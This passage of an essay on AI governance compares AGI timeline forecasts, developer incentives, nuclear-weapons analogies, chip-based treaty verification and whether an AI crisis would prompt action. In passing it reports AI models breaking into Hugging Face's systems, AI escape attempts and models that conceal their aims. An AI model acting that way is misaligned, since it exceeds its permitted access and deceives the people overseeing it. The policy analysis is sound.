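| Forecast | Date | Years left, at most | Past lags that would fit |
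|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 35–65% chance | Before 2028 | 1 | None |
| Expert panel, 25% chance | By 2039 | 13 | 3 years, and 13 only just |
| Expert panel, median | 2050 | 24 | 3, 13 and 18 years |
| Expert panel, 75% chance | By 2065 | 39 | All |

The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. There is a 20% chance that it doesn't, so the overall chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and roughly 40% by 2050.

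The two forecasts also use different standards. The panel's AGI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the desk-based tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is in most respects easier than the other forecast's standard of beating top experts at nearly everything, so the disagreement is probably larger than the difference in dates.

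Neither forecast is very reliable. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and Todd's scores suggest that experts tend to be too slow. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and relied on METR more than on any other source. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration they now infer had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model, so their forecast could reverse just as quickly.

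If the short forecast is right, a response as fast as the fastest in the record would come about two years late. That fastest response was also to an easy case, and the quickest international measures among the seven cases took 13 years. The biologists' moratorium and the two Chernobyl treaties came much faster, but the biologists imposed the moratorium on themselves, and the treaties required little of the countries that signed them.

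### Who gains, and who might cooperate

People acted early when those who had to act stood to gain from it, but with AI most of the gains come from continuing to develop it. A climate campaigner points out in *Notes from the other existential risk* that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI developers are pursuing very large benefits, so the argument for restraint is harder to make than it was for climate. Governments also want AI for their armed forces.

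Advanced AI also has no obvious harmless substitute. Customers who gave up CFCs still got cold refrigerators, but a less capable AI can't replace a more capable one if people are paying for capability. Companies could sell systems that do only one job, such as designing proteins, but they would have to give up the general-purpose products they now compete on. One developer that lost control of a powerful system could harm everyone, so safety may depend on the participant with the weakest precautions, as it did in the gene-splicing moratorium.

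On the other side, AI has only a handful of leading developers and perhaps one or two dozen countries that matter, by the campaigner's estimate, while climate change has billions of emitters. Having fewer parties makes an agreement easier to negotiate but doesn't guarantee one. The Baruch Plan failed with even fewer, and the number of AI developers may grow.

AI companies have also been more open about the danger than Exxon was about climate change. Anthropic told potential investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Such openness should shorten the argument over whether the danger is real. It does less to slow development, because a company can warn about an AI race while still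 competing in it.

AI may also help with defence, for example by monitoring other AI systems or finding software flaws before attackers do. No earlier threat offered anything similar. More CFCs, for instance, could never repair the ozone layer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to exploit this argument. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they had to rush to build a better AI for pandemic defence. These tools are also useful only if people can trust them, and a model that conceals its aims would be unreliable for defence.

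### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their subjects include the scientists who tried to control atomic energy in the 1940s, ideas from Cold War strategy, the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an AI agency, and government regulation of nuclear power stations.

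Several of these works use history as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable shared interest in restraint on AI. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. A leading AI company therefore can't count on secrecy to give it a long lead at the end for safety research.

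Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to hold. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and it changes much faster. After Hiroshima it was clear what the bomb could do, but people still disagree about what AI might do.

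Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what won't work, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a fair defence, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because similarities and differences both count as lessons. On this view, nuclear history can help people think about AI, but it gives them little reason to expect the same outcome.

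The most practical idea from the comparison concerns verification. Sastry and colleagues propose controlling advanced computer chips, which are physical objects made by a small number of suppliers, much as the American consultants of 1946 proposed controlling uranium. Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear treaties if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

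Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once somebody releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), others can copy the model without repeating the training. Nuclear weapons cannot be copied this way. So chip controls would probably do more to limit the training of new models than to contain models already in circulation.

### Whether a crisis would bring action

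Many people expect a smaller AI disaster to prompt governments to prevent a larger one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some of the forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias gives their view some support.

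Governments can also move quickly when they already have the power to act. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order is good evidence that a government can restrict the use of AI, but weaker evidence that it would stop a company from building a more powerful system.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning shot would be enough. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may see nothing alarming until it is too late. A superintelligent AI, in their view, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people could blame the terrorist who misused it or the flaw that let it happen. They note that COVID-19 may have started with a laboratory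 accident, yet governments have not agreed on a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research.

Events since they wrote this in August 2025 are the strongest answer to it. They described the response to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug and expected people to treat later escape attempts as old news. But the 2026 break-ins made headlines and helped bring about the White House accord and stronger bills in Congress. Their doubts about whether people would act have proved more accurate, since the United States still has no binding limit on how fast companies develop AI.

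Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They think a major crisis will probably be needed to break the international deadlock, and they compared three past crises to see what made reform possible. Governments adopted much stricter banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which had hurt all the major economies at once. Its causes were fairly clear, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The paper contrasts this with COVID-19, when governments argued about the origin of the virus, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

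The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was a smaller test. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act or a plan for doing so.

By these standards, an AI crisis could easily turn out like COVID-19. An accident at an American company might look to China like an American problem, and people would probably dispute the cause. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some people argued that the incident was only a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The record also includes only three crises, all of which left governments intact and able to respond, whereas an AI that had escaped control might not.

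Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Chatham House that people must prepare before a crisis. Chesterman and Hall (2026) go further in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* and call for an international AI agency now. Chatham House suggests that governments agree in advance on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, so that crossing one triggers a prepared response without a new treaty. This could save months, but governments would first have to agree on the lines while the deadlock still holds.
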